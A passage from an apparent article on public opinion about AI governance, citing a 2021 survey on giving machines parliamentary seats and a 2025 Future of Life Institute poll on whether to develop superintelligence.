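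The survey predates ChatGPT, so most respondents had little experience of capable AI, and some may mainly have been expressing a low opinion of politicians. More recent polling is about whether to build superintelligence at all. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. Rost reports that more than 133,000 people have signed the Institute's statement on superintelligence, but they are not a representative sample of the public.

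Giving a machine some seats in a national parliament is also a much smaller step than giving it final authority over the world. Human members could outvote the machine, and voters could take away its seats at the next election. Respondents to the 2021 survey were not asked whether they would accept a machine they could not remove, or one built by a rival country.
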